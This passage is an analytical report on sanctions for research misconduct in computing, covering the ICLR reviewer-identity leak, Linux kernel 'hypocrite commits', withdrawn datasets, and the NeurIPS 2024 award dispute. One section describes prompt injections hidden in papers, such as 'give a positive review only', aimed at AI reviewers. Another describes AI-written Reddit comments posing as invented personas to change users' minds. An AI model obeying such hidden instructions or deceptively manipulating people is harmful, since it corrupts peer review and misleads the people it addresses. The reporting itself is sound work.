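On 27 November 2025, the organisers of ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but someone had already collected and circulated the details of over 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total. The next morning the organisers found that public comments on 600 papers identified the reviewers. They also received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and learned that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

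People might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so the organisers could not trust any score that had changed during the discussion between authors and reviewers. They considered starting again with new reviewers, but this would have created far too much work. Instead, by the end of 28 November, they had frozen the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their state before it began, and given every paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had until 6 January to read the original reviews and the discussion and recommend a decision.

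Restoring the scores removed most of what a bribe or threat could have gained, without anyone having to prove that one had taken place. But it also cancelled increases that honest authors had earned by answering criticism, unless the new area chair also found their answers convincing. ICLR later reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, which is reassuring about the conference as a whole, though some authors may still have lost out.

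The organisers also identified the person who had widely shared the names, and banned that person from ICLR and OpenReview. They investigated every reported case of collusion, threats and harassment, banned the members of the ICLR community who were responsible, and desk-rejected their papers. They did not publish how many people they banned or for how long. Many of the culprits came from outside the community, and a ban has little effect on someone who never meant to submit a paper.

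### Instructions hidden for AI reviewers

Authors can also manipulate a review without knowing who the reviewer is. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 arXiv preprints containing instructions such as "give a positive review only", in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss but a chatbot would process. Nature found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The practice may have started in November 2024, when an Nvidia scientist suggested it on social media to people tired of harsh reviews from LLMs.

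Some authors claimed they were setting a trap. A professor at Waseda University in Japan, who co-wrote one of the papers, called the hidden text a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A trap only has to reveal that the reviewer used a chatbot, as ICML's hidden phrases did in 2026, so it does not need to ask for praise.

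ICML ruled in its *Publication Ethics*, updated on 11 July 2025, that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review is misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use LLMs. By analogy, an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

The chairs had found a handful of such papers among those already accepted, but did not reject them. They thought rejection was too severe when the conference was about a week away and authors had probably arranged their travel. They reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board, which do not appear to have announced any penalty. Oddly, ACL treated careless references more severely a year later than ICML had initially treated deliberate attempts to rig reviews. ACL withdrew acceptances over invented references despite the same concern about travel.

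The Blog of the APA interviewed an author whose paper a major conference had desk-rejected for "scientific misconduct" because it contained a hidden prompt. The conference had no explicit rule against such prompts, and the author learned of its objection only from the rejection. The author had not consulted any co-authors beforehand, and compared the prompt to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a thief at work.

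A clear rule would have been fairer, but anyone who hides a request for praise in invisible text can guess that the organisers would not approve. ICML's 2026 rules are clear, and they let the chairs reject all of an author's papers for one hidden prompt. This offence is much easier to prove than collusion because the evidence is in the submitted file. Lin points out that authors could insert a prompt for the review period and delete it before publication. Readers would not see it, but the conference would still have the copy it sent to reviewers.

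### How long bans last and where they apply

ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* sets out a scale with five levels, which the society last updated in 2023.

| Level | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| I | A correctable mistake, or a clear lack of intent | Warning, and correction of a published paper |
| II | Harm that requires a retraction, even if unintended | Retraction or rejection of the paper |
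| III | Conduct that a reasonable person would have known was inappropriate | As level II, plus a one-year ban |
| IV | Intentional or repeated misconduct | As level II, plus a two-year ban |
| V | Egregious misconduct, or repeated significant misconduct | As level II, plus a five-year ban, notice to the employer, and referral to the ethics committee |

The ACM can adjust these penalties in special circumstances or impose several bans in a row, so a ban can last longer than five years. The longest ban in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* is 25 years. The ACM imposed it on a conference organiser who took part in inserting citations of the organisers' own work into other people's papers, in misconduct that affected over 100 papers. It gave a much shorter ban of one year, the same length as arXiv's, to a professor who failed to check on students who had used AI to produce a list of citations.

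Such findings are uncommon. The ACM received 376 complaints in its 2017 to 2025 financial years. It upheld 115, found no violation in 68, dismissed 95 without an investigation and had not resolved the other 98. Resolved cases took nearly eight months on average. Only 14 of the 82 complaints in 2025 concerned peer review. Nobody knows how many offences went unreported, but these figures would do little to deter someone considering collusion.

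Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reported that the IEEE permanently expelled three volunteer editors and banned them from publishing with it again after finding systematic violations in the peer review of one of its journals.

A ban from a large society covers many venues. An ACM ban applies to all its journals, conferences, magazines and books, and SIGCHI, its human-computer interaction group, describes a central database of violations. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR belong to other organisations, so a researcher banned by the ACM can still submit to them unless those organisations also bar the researcher.

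A publishing ban is harder to evade than a reviewing ban, because an author who uses a false name gets no credit for the paper. Someone barred from reviewing might return under a stolen identity, as the 94 fake profiles suggest.

### Sharing records between conferences

The 2024 NeurIPS policy lets the main machine learning conferences share some records. NeurIPS can place its submissions, reviews, scores and names on a secure server, where ICLR, ICML and OpenReview may read them and run software on them if they agree not to make copies. Those organisations can give NeurIPS access to their records in return. Two reviewers who praise each other's papers once may share the same taste, but coincidence is a much less likely explanation if they do it at five conferences in a row.

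NeurIPS also defines collusion to include manipulating reviews at these other organisations, so it can suspend someone for what they did at ICML. But it has not promised to enforce another conference's bans, and it does not appear to have announced any case it solved by sharing data.

ICML keeps a list of people it finds to have violated its ethics standards, and may share it with conferences, journals or "other organizations" that want it for making decisions. Those organizations could include employers. ICML's published rules do not specify how long a name stays on the list, whether the person is told, or how to get a mistake corrected. The rules also treat a breach of the LLM policy as a matter of peer-review ethics, so a reviewer who misused a chatbot could be on the same list as the leader of a collusion ring.

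A list like this makes a ban more effective because an offender cannot simply move to the next conference, but it also spreads any mistake. A hasty desk rejection does limited damage if it is wrong, while an innocent person named on a shared list could lose opportunities for years. The ACM's appeals rules allow 30 days for a written appeal, and NeurIPS offers an appeal before a penalty takes effect. A conference that receives a name from ICML would need to know whether the person had a similar chance to appeal.

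### Whether to name offenders

After the ISCA case, the ACM set up a committee to consider how much it should disclose about people who break its rules. The committee explained a draft policy in Communications of the ACM, and the draft was open for comment until April 2023. It allowed the ACM to tell employers and leaders of the affected community about serious offenders. The ACM could also give their names to other organisations that agreed to confidentiality, if there was evidence that this would reduce harm.

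The committee argued that when a society keeps its penalties secret, people may assume it does nothing. If they know it acts, they will report more misconduct, and offences should become rarer over time. This argument is plausible, but the committee offered no data to support it.

It also acknowledged that disclosure can do harm. People may bring up an offence long after the offender has reformed, and communities have shunned offenders far beyond the official penalty. In some cases, mere suspicion of an investigation has damaged a career.

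A law firm that reviewed the draft warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Leaving out the name would not remove this risk if people familiar with the case could still identify the person. The firm added that the ACM had no duty to name known harassers, and that its rules already allowed disclosure in cases of serious harm. A volunteer-run conference with less evidence and less money has even more reason to be cautious.

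Sharing names confidentially is a reasonable compromise for stopping known offenders, since only the people who enforce a ban need to know who is banned. It does little to deter others, who may never hear that anyone was punished. Anonymised case reports like the ACM's can partly fix this, and ICLR could have published the number and length of its bans without identifying anyone.

Some researchers do not seem worried about punishment. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* documents online posts in which people openly invite strangers to be bidding partners. The posts always name the conference and usually give the poster's subject area.

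## Retraction and withdrawal: the Linux kernel experiment and the retired image datasets

A ban keeps a researcher's future papers out of a venue but does not remove those already published. The main sanction for a published paper is retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Authors can also withdraw a paper themselves before publication or take a dataset offline. In three well-known cases of research on people who had not consented, the researchers withdrew the work themselves, usually under pressure from outsiders, and no venue retracted anything.

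### What a retraction changes

A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice attached, so anyone who follows a citation to it can learn what happened. The ACM treats retraction and removal as separate measures. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status, but it appears not to have done so over the invented references found in 2025.

The notice reaches only people who read the copy it is attached to, and a machine learning paper usually exists in several places. ICML's papers appear in the proceedings series PMLR and TMLR's on OpenReview, while NeurIPS and JMLR host their own. Many authors also have a preprint on arXiv, code on GitHub, and perhaps a dataset or model on a third site. A venue can mark only its own version. Even the authors cannot fully erase a preprint, because arXiv adds a withdrawal notice as the newest version and keeps the earlier ones available. Retraction is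 therefore more reliable at removing credit for a paper than at removing access to its contents.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about 12,229 of 38,422 retracted papers, or one in three, were in peS2o, a large collection of research papers used to train language models. In 79% of the 145 confirmed cases examined, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on this text would learn the discredited result without the warning.

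The same researchers drew 400 retracted papers at random and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of research, which had 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 of the papers (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may be harmless, since people also cite retracted papers to criticise them. The researchers tried to check how the later works used the papers, but publishers' websites blocked access to much of the text, and the check failed its own quality test. Nearly half of the 38,422 papers came from health and biology, so the figures are only a rough guide to machine learning.

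### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers around the world maintain the kernel by emailing one another proposed changes, called patches, and senior developers called maintainers decide which to accept. Wu and Lu sent what they called "hypocrite commits", patches that appeared to fix small problems but were meant to introduce new ones.

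The researchers sent the patches from two Gmail accounts under false names, one of them James Bond. The *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, lists five patches. One was an ordinary fix sent from a fake account by accident. Three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them. The researchers intended the remaining patch to contain a bug too, but they misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, and the patch was correct.

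No flaw from the experiment reached users, so those harmed were mostly the maintainers, who had not agreed to take part. One maintainer assumed the sender was a beginner and explained how to fix a bad patch. The sender already knew the patch was bad and ignored the advice. The board described reviewers' time as the community's scarcest resource, and found it especially hurtful that a university had wasted an attempt to teach.

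Wu and Lu had not asked permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches", as they explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). Any security test faces this difficulty, but the researchers could have used the standard solution of telling a few project leaders, who could approve the test without warning the people reviewing the patches. Wu and Lu (2021) accepted this in the letter withdrawing their paper.

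### What the conference did

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper in November 2020 for its 2021 meeting. All four reviewers recommended acceptance, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. Because the reviewers agreed, the program committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting. One committee member had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern in a review, and IEEE S&P (2021) admitted in a May 2021 statement that it had missed the comment.

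People began to object as soon as the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. On 1 December Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues, a group of security researchers and engineers, wrote to the program chairs asking them to reconsider the acceptance "at once". The chairs instead told the authors to seek a ruling from their university's institutional review board. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects and so was outside its authority, and the chairs kept the paper in the program.

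The researchers got the review board's ruling only after they had run the experiment, which they later called a mistake. The ruling was also weak. When the committee read the paperwork in April 2021, it concluded that the board had not received enough detail about the study. Review boards also deal mainly with risks to individual participants, and may know nothing about the dangers specific to security research.

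The committee reopened the case only after the maintainers' anger became public that April. This time all its members took part, exchanging more than 170 recorded messages. They judged the study against the Menlo Report, the 2012 US guidelines on ethics in computing research, and found that it had violated the autonomy of the people it affected. They also found that it had created unnecessary risks, since a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have produced equally good or better evidence.

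They also found technical faults. The paper described the patches ambiguously and in places misleadingly, and its experiments did not convincingly support its main claims. The original reviewers had missed these faults because reviewers rarely read source code. The ethical complaint therefore led to a much closer check of the science than a top-rated paper normally gets.

Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the chairs could hold a planned vote on whether to retract it. The conference announced no ban or other penalty for the authors in its statement. For 2022 it created an ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of technical merit, and added boxes to its forms so that authors and reviewers could flag a concern.

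Withdrawal did not make the paper disappear. Nine days later, the Linux board's report still linked to a copy on another website.

### What the university and the maintainers did

The University of Minnesota's computer science department learned the details of the research on 21 April 2021, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). It suspended the project the same day and promised to investigate the method and how the university had approved it. On 9 May the department confirmed the maintainers' findings, with one small addition, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). It apologised and promised to educate its staff and students better, but did not announce a penalty for either author.

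The maintainers were far harsher. They were reacting to poor patches that Aditya Pakki, a researcher in the same group, sent in early April. Pakki was not an author of the withdrawn paper and said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, did not believe this and thought the experiment had resumed. On 20 April he called for a halt to patches from the university. Under the terms described in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), maintainers should reject anything from the university's addresses by default unless the sender could prove that it was a valid fix.

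Kroah-Hartman also prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier changes from the kernel and listed 68 more for inspection. A full review by dozens of developers found 349 of 435 changes (80%) correct, contradicting his claim that the state of those 68 proved the university's submissions had been "almost universally wrong". Another 39 needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed a further 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or (in one case) was removed at its author's request. The university maintained that all its patches from before the experiment, and those from April 2021, were sent in good faith.

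On 23 April the Linux Foundation, which supports the project, wrote to the university demanding that the researchers disclose every flawed patch and withdraw the paper, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported that it also wanted the university's future ethics reviews to ensure that people consented to experiments on them. Kroah-Hartman refused to discuss anything else until the university had acted.

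### Why the ban worked faster than the complaints

Critics had been asking for the paper's removal since December without success. Wu and Lu withdrew it six days after the ban and three days after the Linux Foundation's letter. They may already have been considering this, and the conference's new inquiry must have worried them too. But the uproar led to that inquiry, so the maintainers probably deserve most of the credit for the withdrawal.

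The Linux kernel maintainers had an advantage over a conference because their ban on the whole university embarrassed people with authority over Wu and Lu, who then had their own reasons to intervene. A retraction would only have taken one paper away from the two authors.

This pressure fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Anyone at the university who worked on Linux came under suspicion, and Pakki's honest but poor patches looked like part of an attack. Edge thought this "obviously unfair" but saw no workable alternative. The ban was also a poor security measure, because the fake patches had come from Gmail and a rule against university addresses would have let all of them through.

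*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) describes the ban as one of the largest in the history of the Linux community, and notes that smaller bans for bad-faith submissions are much more common. The maintainers told the university it could regain their trust by appointing an experienced developer to check patches before anyone sent them, as many companies already did. Until then, its patches would "continue to find a chilly reception".

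The advisory board also promised to write guidance for researchers, and some have followed it. Under the board's guidelines, kernel developers consent in advance to research that involves good-faith contributions. This is a modest result, but it gave researchers a legitimate way to contribute to the kernel as part of their research, which Wu and Lu had done improperly. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) reports that its team sent real fixes for 32 issues, obtained a waiver from its faculty's ethics committee, and kept to the guidelines.

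### An AI experiment on Reddit that nobody submitted

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich, like the Linux researchers, ran an experiment without its subjects' knowledge. The Linux researchers had a paper that a conference could reconsider, but no venue ever became involved in the Zurich case.

The team wanted to find out whether language models could change people's minds. It used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some comments came from invented characters, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

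For some comments, another AI model read the target's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* showed that the researchers' instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers knew that the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. They apologised but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible.

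Their university's ethics committee had told them in advance that the project was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not legally binding at Zurich, and the team went ahead without following it.

The forum's moderators complained to the university when they learned of the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. The university replied that this was outside its purview, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance.

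Others disagreed about the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst said that participants provide a service and must therefore learn of the risks, "even if those risks are low". On that view, the university's estimate of the risk doesn't determine whether the team could skip consent.

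The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method deceives nobody, though it can't directly show whether a real person in a live conversation would change their mind. The Zurich team could also have recruited volunteers and told them that some of the arguments might come from AI.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said the decision was their own, and promised that its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

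A conference or journal could have added little, since there was no submission to reject or published paper to retract. It would not have known whom to ban either, because the university withheld the researchers' names on privacy grounds. The penalties that mattered came from the researchers' employer, which could discipline them, and from a company, which could close accounts and threaten to sue.

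A venue might still have influenced the team earlier. People usually run experiments like this to publish them. If the leading journals had announced they would refuse any study that deceived an online community against its rules, the researchers would have had less to gain from going ahead. But the findings can spread without a journal. The team had already posted a preliminary write-up, and after the team removed public access, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded.

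### A journal retraction over missing consent

Another Reddit study shows what a journal can do after publication. It raised the same question about consent, though it involved no AI. A British team collected posts from r/schizophrenia to study how people experience being diagnosed with schizophrenia. They anonymised the posts and published the results in June 2024 in *Current Psychology*, a Springer Nature journal.

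Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the forum required researchers to get the moderators' approval and that this team had not asked. Members worried that readers could identify them, and a moderator explained how hard it is for someone with paranoia to speak even semi-anonymously. The authors had stated in the paper that they had ethical approval, but they retracted the paper after many complaints and discussions with other researchers and people with the illness. The lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress they had caused.

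The grounds for retraction were ethical, and neither the authors nor the journal suggested that the findings were wrong. Some readers of Retraction Watch thought this was an improper use of retraction, because the posts were public and anonymous and the researchers had only read them. Others replied that a group that has asked not to be studied without permission is different from passers-by. Springer Nature has no general rule for such cases. Its head of journals policy cited the lack of consistent standards, commended the authors, and said that the journal decides each case separately.

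The British team arguably did less harm than the Zurich team, which deceived people and tried to change their opinions. But only the British team has a retraction on its record, because it had published a paper. Researchers who abandon an unpublished study after a scandal avoid a retraction.

### Three datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Machine learning researchers train and test their programs on shared datasets of images or text, and a popular dataset can support thousands of papers. Because so much work can depend on it, a dataset that its creators regret releasing is much harder to withdraw than a bad paper.

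DukeMTMC, a typical example, consists of footage that eight surveillance cameras recorded on the campus of Duke University in 2014. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) explains that the people filmed had not consented, and that researchers in the United States, Europe and China could download the footage. Duke took it down on 2 June 2019, after an investigation by Harvey and LaPlace and a report in the *Financial Times*. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs from the web, went offline the same year.

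The third dataset, Tiny Images, contained 80 million very small pictures gathered by searching the internet for the nouns in a dictionary-like database, and some of the nouns were slurs. After the audit in *Large image datasets* (2020) exposed the offensive categories, the dataset's creators withdrew the whole collection. The team behind ImageNet, another image dataset, kept theirs but planned to remove 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people, which the team judged potentially offensive.

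People kept using the three datasets after they were withdrawn. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises a study by Peng and colleagues, which found that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available on file-sharing sites and in derived datasets. Published papers, including peer-reviewed ones, used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in the following months.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for software projects still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. Its search on 10 December 2022 found four, while an earlier study it cites found 21 on GitHub. The researchers typed the dataset's name into search engines, after a first search on GitHub itself turned up no machine learning systems. This method misses private code and anything that uses the data under another name, so it gives only a minimum count and little evidence of whether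 use was declining.

### Why copies defeat withdrawal

Once others have downloaded a dataset, its creators can't make them delete it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that MS-Celeb-1M remained on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, where people kept downloading it. Licences are no more effective. Companies obtained MegaFace, another collection of faces, even though 69% of its images had licences that prohibited commercial use.

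Some people who keep using a withdrawn dataset may not know that they should stop. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a case study of six prominent withdrawals, in three of which, including DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the creators gave no reason. Users could mistake a missing download page for a broken link. Papers with Code gave clearer notice about Tiny Images, with a prominent warning on the dataset's page that researchers should not use it. Users may also have a legal reason for caution, since merely downloading some datasets can create liability, according to *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025).

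Derived datasets are harder to deal with than copies. A researcher may crop images of people from surveillance footage, correct the labels on a set of faces, or combine parts of several collections, then release the result under a new name. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that the original's warnings and documentation get lost in the process. Someone who downloads the new version may not know where the pictures came from.

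Some derived datasets do not share the faults of their source. CIFAR-10, which many students use to learn image recognition, is a small labelled selection from Tiny Images. Its ten categories are ordinary objects and animals, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, so the slurs that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images do not affect it. A rule against everything derived from a withdrawn dataset would ban CIFAR-10 needlessly. Pictures cropped from DukeMTMC do share the fault of their source, because they still show people who did not agree to be filmed.

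Models trained on a dataset can also retain its data after it is withdrawn. LAION-5B, an enormous index of images on the web, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. By then developers had used it to train image generators, and taking it down did not change those models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes experiments in which such generators, given the right captions, produced pictures almost identical to ones in their training data. LAION also could not remove the original pictures, because it supplied only links. When someone found their own medical records through the index and asked for their removal, one of its authors answered that the website hosting the records was responsible for removing them.

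Some critics of these datasets doubt that withdrawal is the right response. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier LAION collection, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying problems. Outsiders can inspect an open dataset and report its problems, but they cannot inspect a company's private one. If every audit leads to a dataset's withdrawal, companies will have another reason to keep theirs secret. This is a good argument for repairing a collection with bad labels, as ImageNet's team did. It is much less persuasive for footage of people who never agreed to appear in it, because an audit does not obtain their consent.

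Venues have some power here because much of the demand for these datasets comes from people who want to publish. A conference could refuse results that rely on a withdrawn dataset unless the authors have a good reason, such as studying its flaws. Organisers could search submissions for the datasets' names, as Bengio and colleagues did at NeurIPS in 2021. To catch derived versions, they would also need someone to maintain a list of those versions' names. These measures wouldn't affect a company that trains a face-recognition product on an old copy of MS-Celeb-1M, because it doesn't need to publish a paper about it.

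## Awards and competition results: NeurIPS 2024 and ImageNet 2015

A venue can also take back an honour, such as a best paper award or a place in a contest, while leaving the paper in its proceedings. Contest organisers do this readily when they catch a cheat, but conferences are far more reluctant to reconsider a paper's award. In the best-known dispute, NeurIPS gave one of its two main awards for 2024 to a paper whose first author faced a lawsuit from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for allegedly sabotaging the company's model training.

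### The prize and the lawsuit

*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (VAR) describes a way to generate images. Earlier programs of the same type built a picture piece by piece, while VAR predicts a coarse version of the whole picture and then increasingly sharp ones, which is faster and gives better results. The award committee chose the paper from the 4,037 in the main track (NeurIPS, 2024).

Its first author, Tian Keyu, did the work as an intern at ByteDance, which dismissed him in August 2024. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance told its staff on 5 November that Tian had attacked a research project's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The site also reports that a Beijing court accepted the company's suit on 25 November and that the paper's award became public on 4 December. The company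 sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it said the interference had not affected its official projects or other business.

Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (2024) that the committees considered all accepted papers equally and judged their scientific merit "without making separate considerations on authorship or other factors", in keeping with the conference's blind reviewing. But VAR had been on arXiv under its authors' names since the spring, so committee members could easily have known who wrote it. NeurIPS chose to disregard authorship, whether or not the committee knew about the accusations.

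An open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, asked the research community to reconsider the award. It also urged ByteDance to retract the paper and work with NeurIPS to withdraw the prize. The letter conceded that the paper was "technically sound" but objected that Tian had sabotaged at least two of his colleagues' projects over five months, and had broken into company systems to get computing power for VAR. NeurIPS let the award stand.

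### Whether the alleged sabotage helped the paper

The last accusation matters most because it is the only one that would connect the misconduct to the winning paper. Tian denied it in an October 2026 podcast, calling the story that he had seized resources for the paper a pure rumour, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

The dates give him some support. NeurIPS submissions were due in May 2024, and according to ByteDance's notice, the attacks took place in June and July. If the notice is right, the attacks came too late to produce the results in the submission.

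Five former colleagues give a different account in a signed statement that they published just after the podcast. According to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), they allege that the sabotage began in March, a few weeks before VAR appeared on arXiv, and that the first target was LlamaGen, another project in the group that generated images in a similar way. They say Tian added random noise to a model that LlamaGen relied on, so that its training kept failing. If that is true, he held back a competing project while finishing his own paper.

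But LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, the chips used to train models, and the colleagues write that large-scale competition for computing had not yet begun. They say the serious conflict came later, between a video project called Goku and a follow-up to VAR that generated images from text and used more than a thousand GPUs. The open letter treats the original paper and the follow-up as one project, but most of the evidence for a fight over resources concerns the follow-up, which did not win the prize.

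### What the court decided

In its first ruling, which Chinese media reported in October 2026, the court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It rejected ByteDance's demand for an apology and its claim for 8 million yuan in tort (wrongful harm outside a contract). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not decided by mid-October.

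Tian admits to some interference. He says another intern had been taking colleagues' computing power and stopping their programs, and that managers did nothing when people complained. So he had a chatbot write a script and used it about five times in roughly ten days to stall or stop that intern's jobs. He told Bloomberg the interference was a "vigilante act" and accepts that it was wrong.

虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) lists files that Tian's former colleagues say they found in his directory. One made a model learn in the wrong direction, and another doubled the size of each training step while the logs showed normal values. A third occasionally made one machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. Code like this is hard to explain as an attempt to free up computing power, since a model that trains badly uses as many chips as one that trains well. The colleagues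 also allege that Tian passed off another group's public model as the VAR follow-up in internal demonstrations, but they have published no technical evidence for that.

Either version is consistent with a breach of contract. Tian's admission and the ruling are enough to say that he interfered with a colleague's research, but the five-month campaign remains an allegation.

### Whether an award judges the paper or honours its authors

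Those who defend the award can say that a prize shows readers which papers deserve their attention. The method in VAR works equally well whatever its first author did to his colleagues. One blogger, in *tiktok intern neurips drama*, was glad that the bad publicity had not swayed the reviewers and committee. Judging only the paper is also practical, because an award committee cannot investigate a dispute inside a company. If accusations alone could keep someone from winning a prize, rivals would have a reason to make them.

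The open letter took the other view, that an award endorses the people who receive it. It argued that honouring Tian would encourage researchers to put success before integrity, and that it contradicted the NeurIPS mission of holding a conference with the "highest ethical standards". It also said, correctly, that the scandal had drawn attention away from the other winners, but that is a weak reason to punish anyone.

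Tian's later career suggests that they were right about what an award does. By October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million, at a valuation of $200 million, for a ten-person company without a public name or product. 虎嗅网's commentator, who is very critical of Tian, thought investors had paid for the words "NeurIPS best paper, first author". Tian himself said that the scandal had brought him attention and that the award had multiplied it. An AI company did withdraw a job offer, and one investment fund dropped out after questioning him about ByteDance. But the award was worth money to him, so withdrawing it would have been a real penalty.

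I think NeurIPS was right to let the award stand in December 2024, when it had an employer's accusation, an open letter and a lawsuit that no court had heard. Its stated reason, that authorship is irrelevant to an award, is less satisfactory because it would still apply if a court had confirmed every charge. NeurIPS could have said that it would reconsider if a court or university established serious research misconduct. That would have protected Tian from a premature judgment while leaving NeurIPS free to act on a later one.

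Even then, NeurIPS would have needed a rule it could apply. Its 2024 integrity policy deals with submitting and reviewing papers, and does not obviously cover stopping a colleague's experiments at a company.

### The other four authors

VAR has five authors, and nobody has publicly accused the other four of sabotage. The second author, Jiang Yi, writes on his home page that he led the work "from initial concept to implementation". If so, withdrawing the award because of an intern's conduct would have taken it from the person with perhaps the best claim to it. Jiang and another co-author, Yuan Zehuan, also ran the research that Tian allegedly disrupted, so withdrawal would have punished some of the alleged victims.

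People who write a prize-winning paper together do not vouch for one another's behaviour at work, whereas the co-authors whose papers ICML rejected in 2026 had at least nominated the reviewer who broke the rules.

A conference can avoid most of this unfairness by penalising the person separately. NeurIPS could have left the award with the paper and, after a proper finding, suspended Tian from attending or submitting. He would still have been first author of a best paper, the most valuable thing he got from the conference, but that seems worth accepting to spare his four co-authors, who may have done nothing wrong.

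### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge had a much simpler case in 2015. They ran a yearly image recognition contest and, between contests, a server on which researchers could test their programs against 100,000 pictures whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers limited submissions to two a week to prevent people from tuning their programs to those pictures.

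Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu made at least 200 submissions to ImageNet, using at least 30 accounts. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March. It then reported an error rate of 4.58%, which would have been the best result so far, ahead of Google's 4.82%.

The organisers published these counts in June 2015. They warned that Baidu's results might not be comparable with those of other teams, and asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, so it missed that year's challenge. The team had announced its result in a preprint between contests, so there was no contest title to revoke, but its claim to the record was no longer credible. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, saying he had told junior engineers to exceed the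 limit.

### How repeated testing inflates a score

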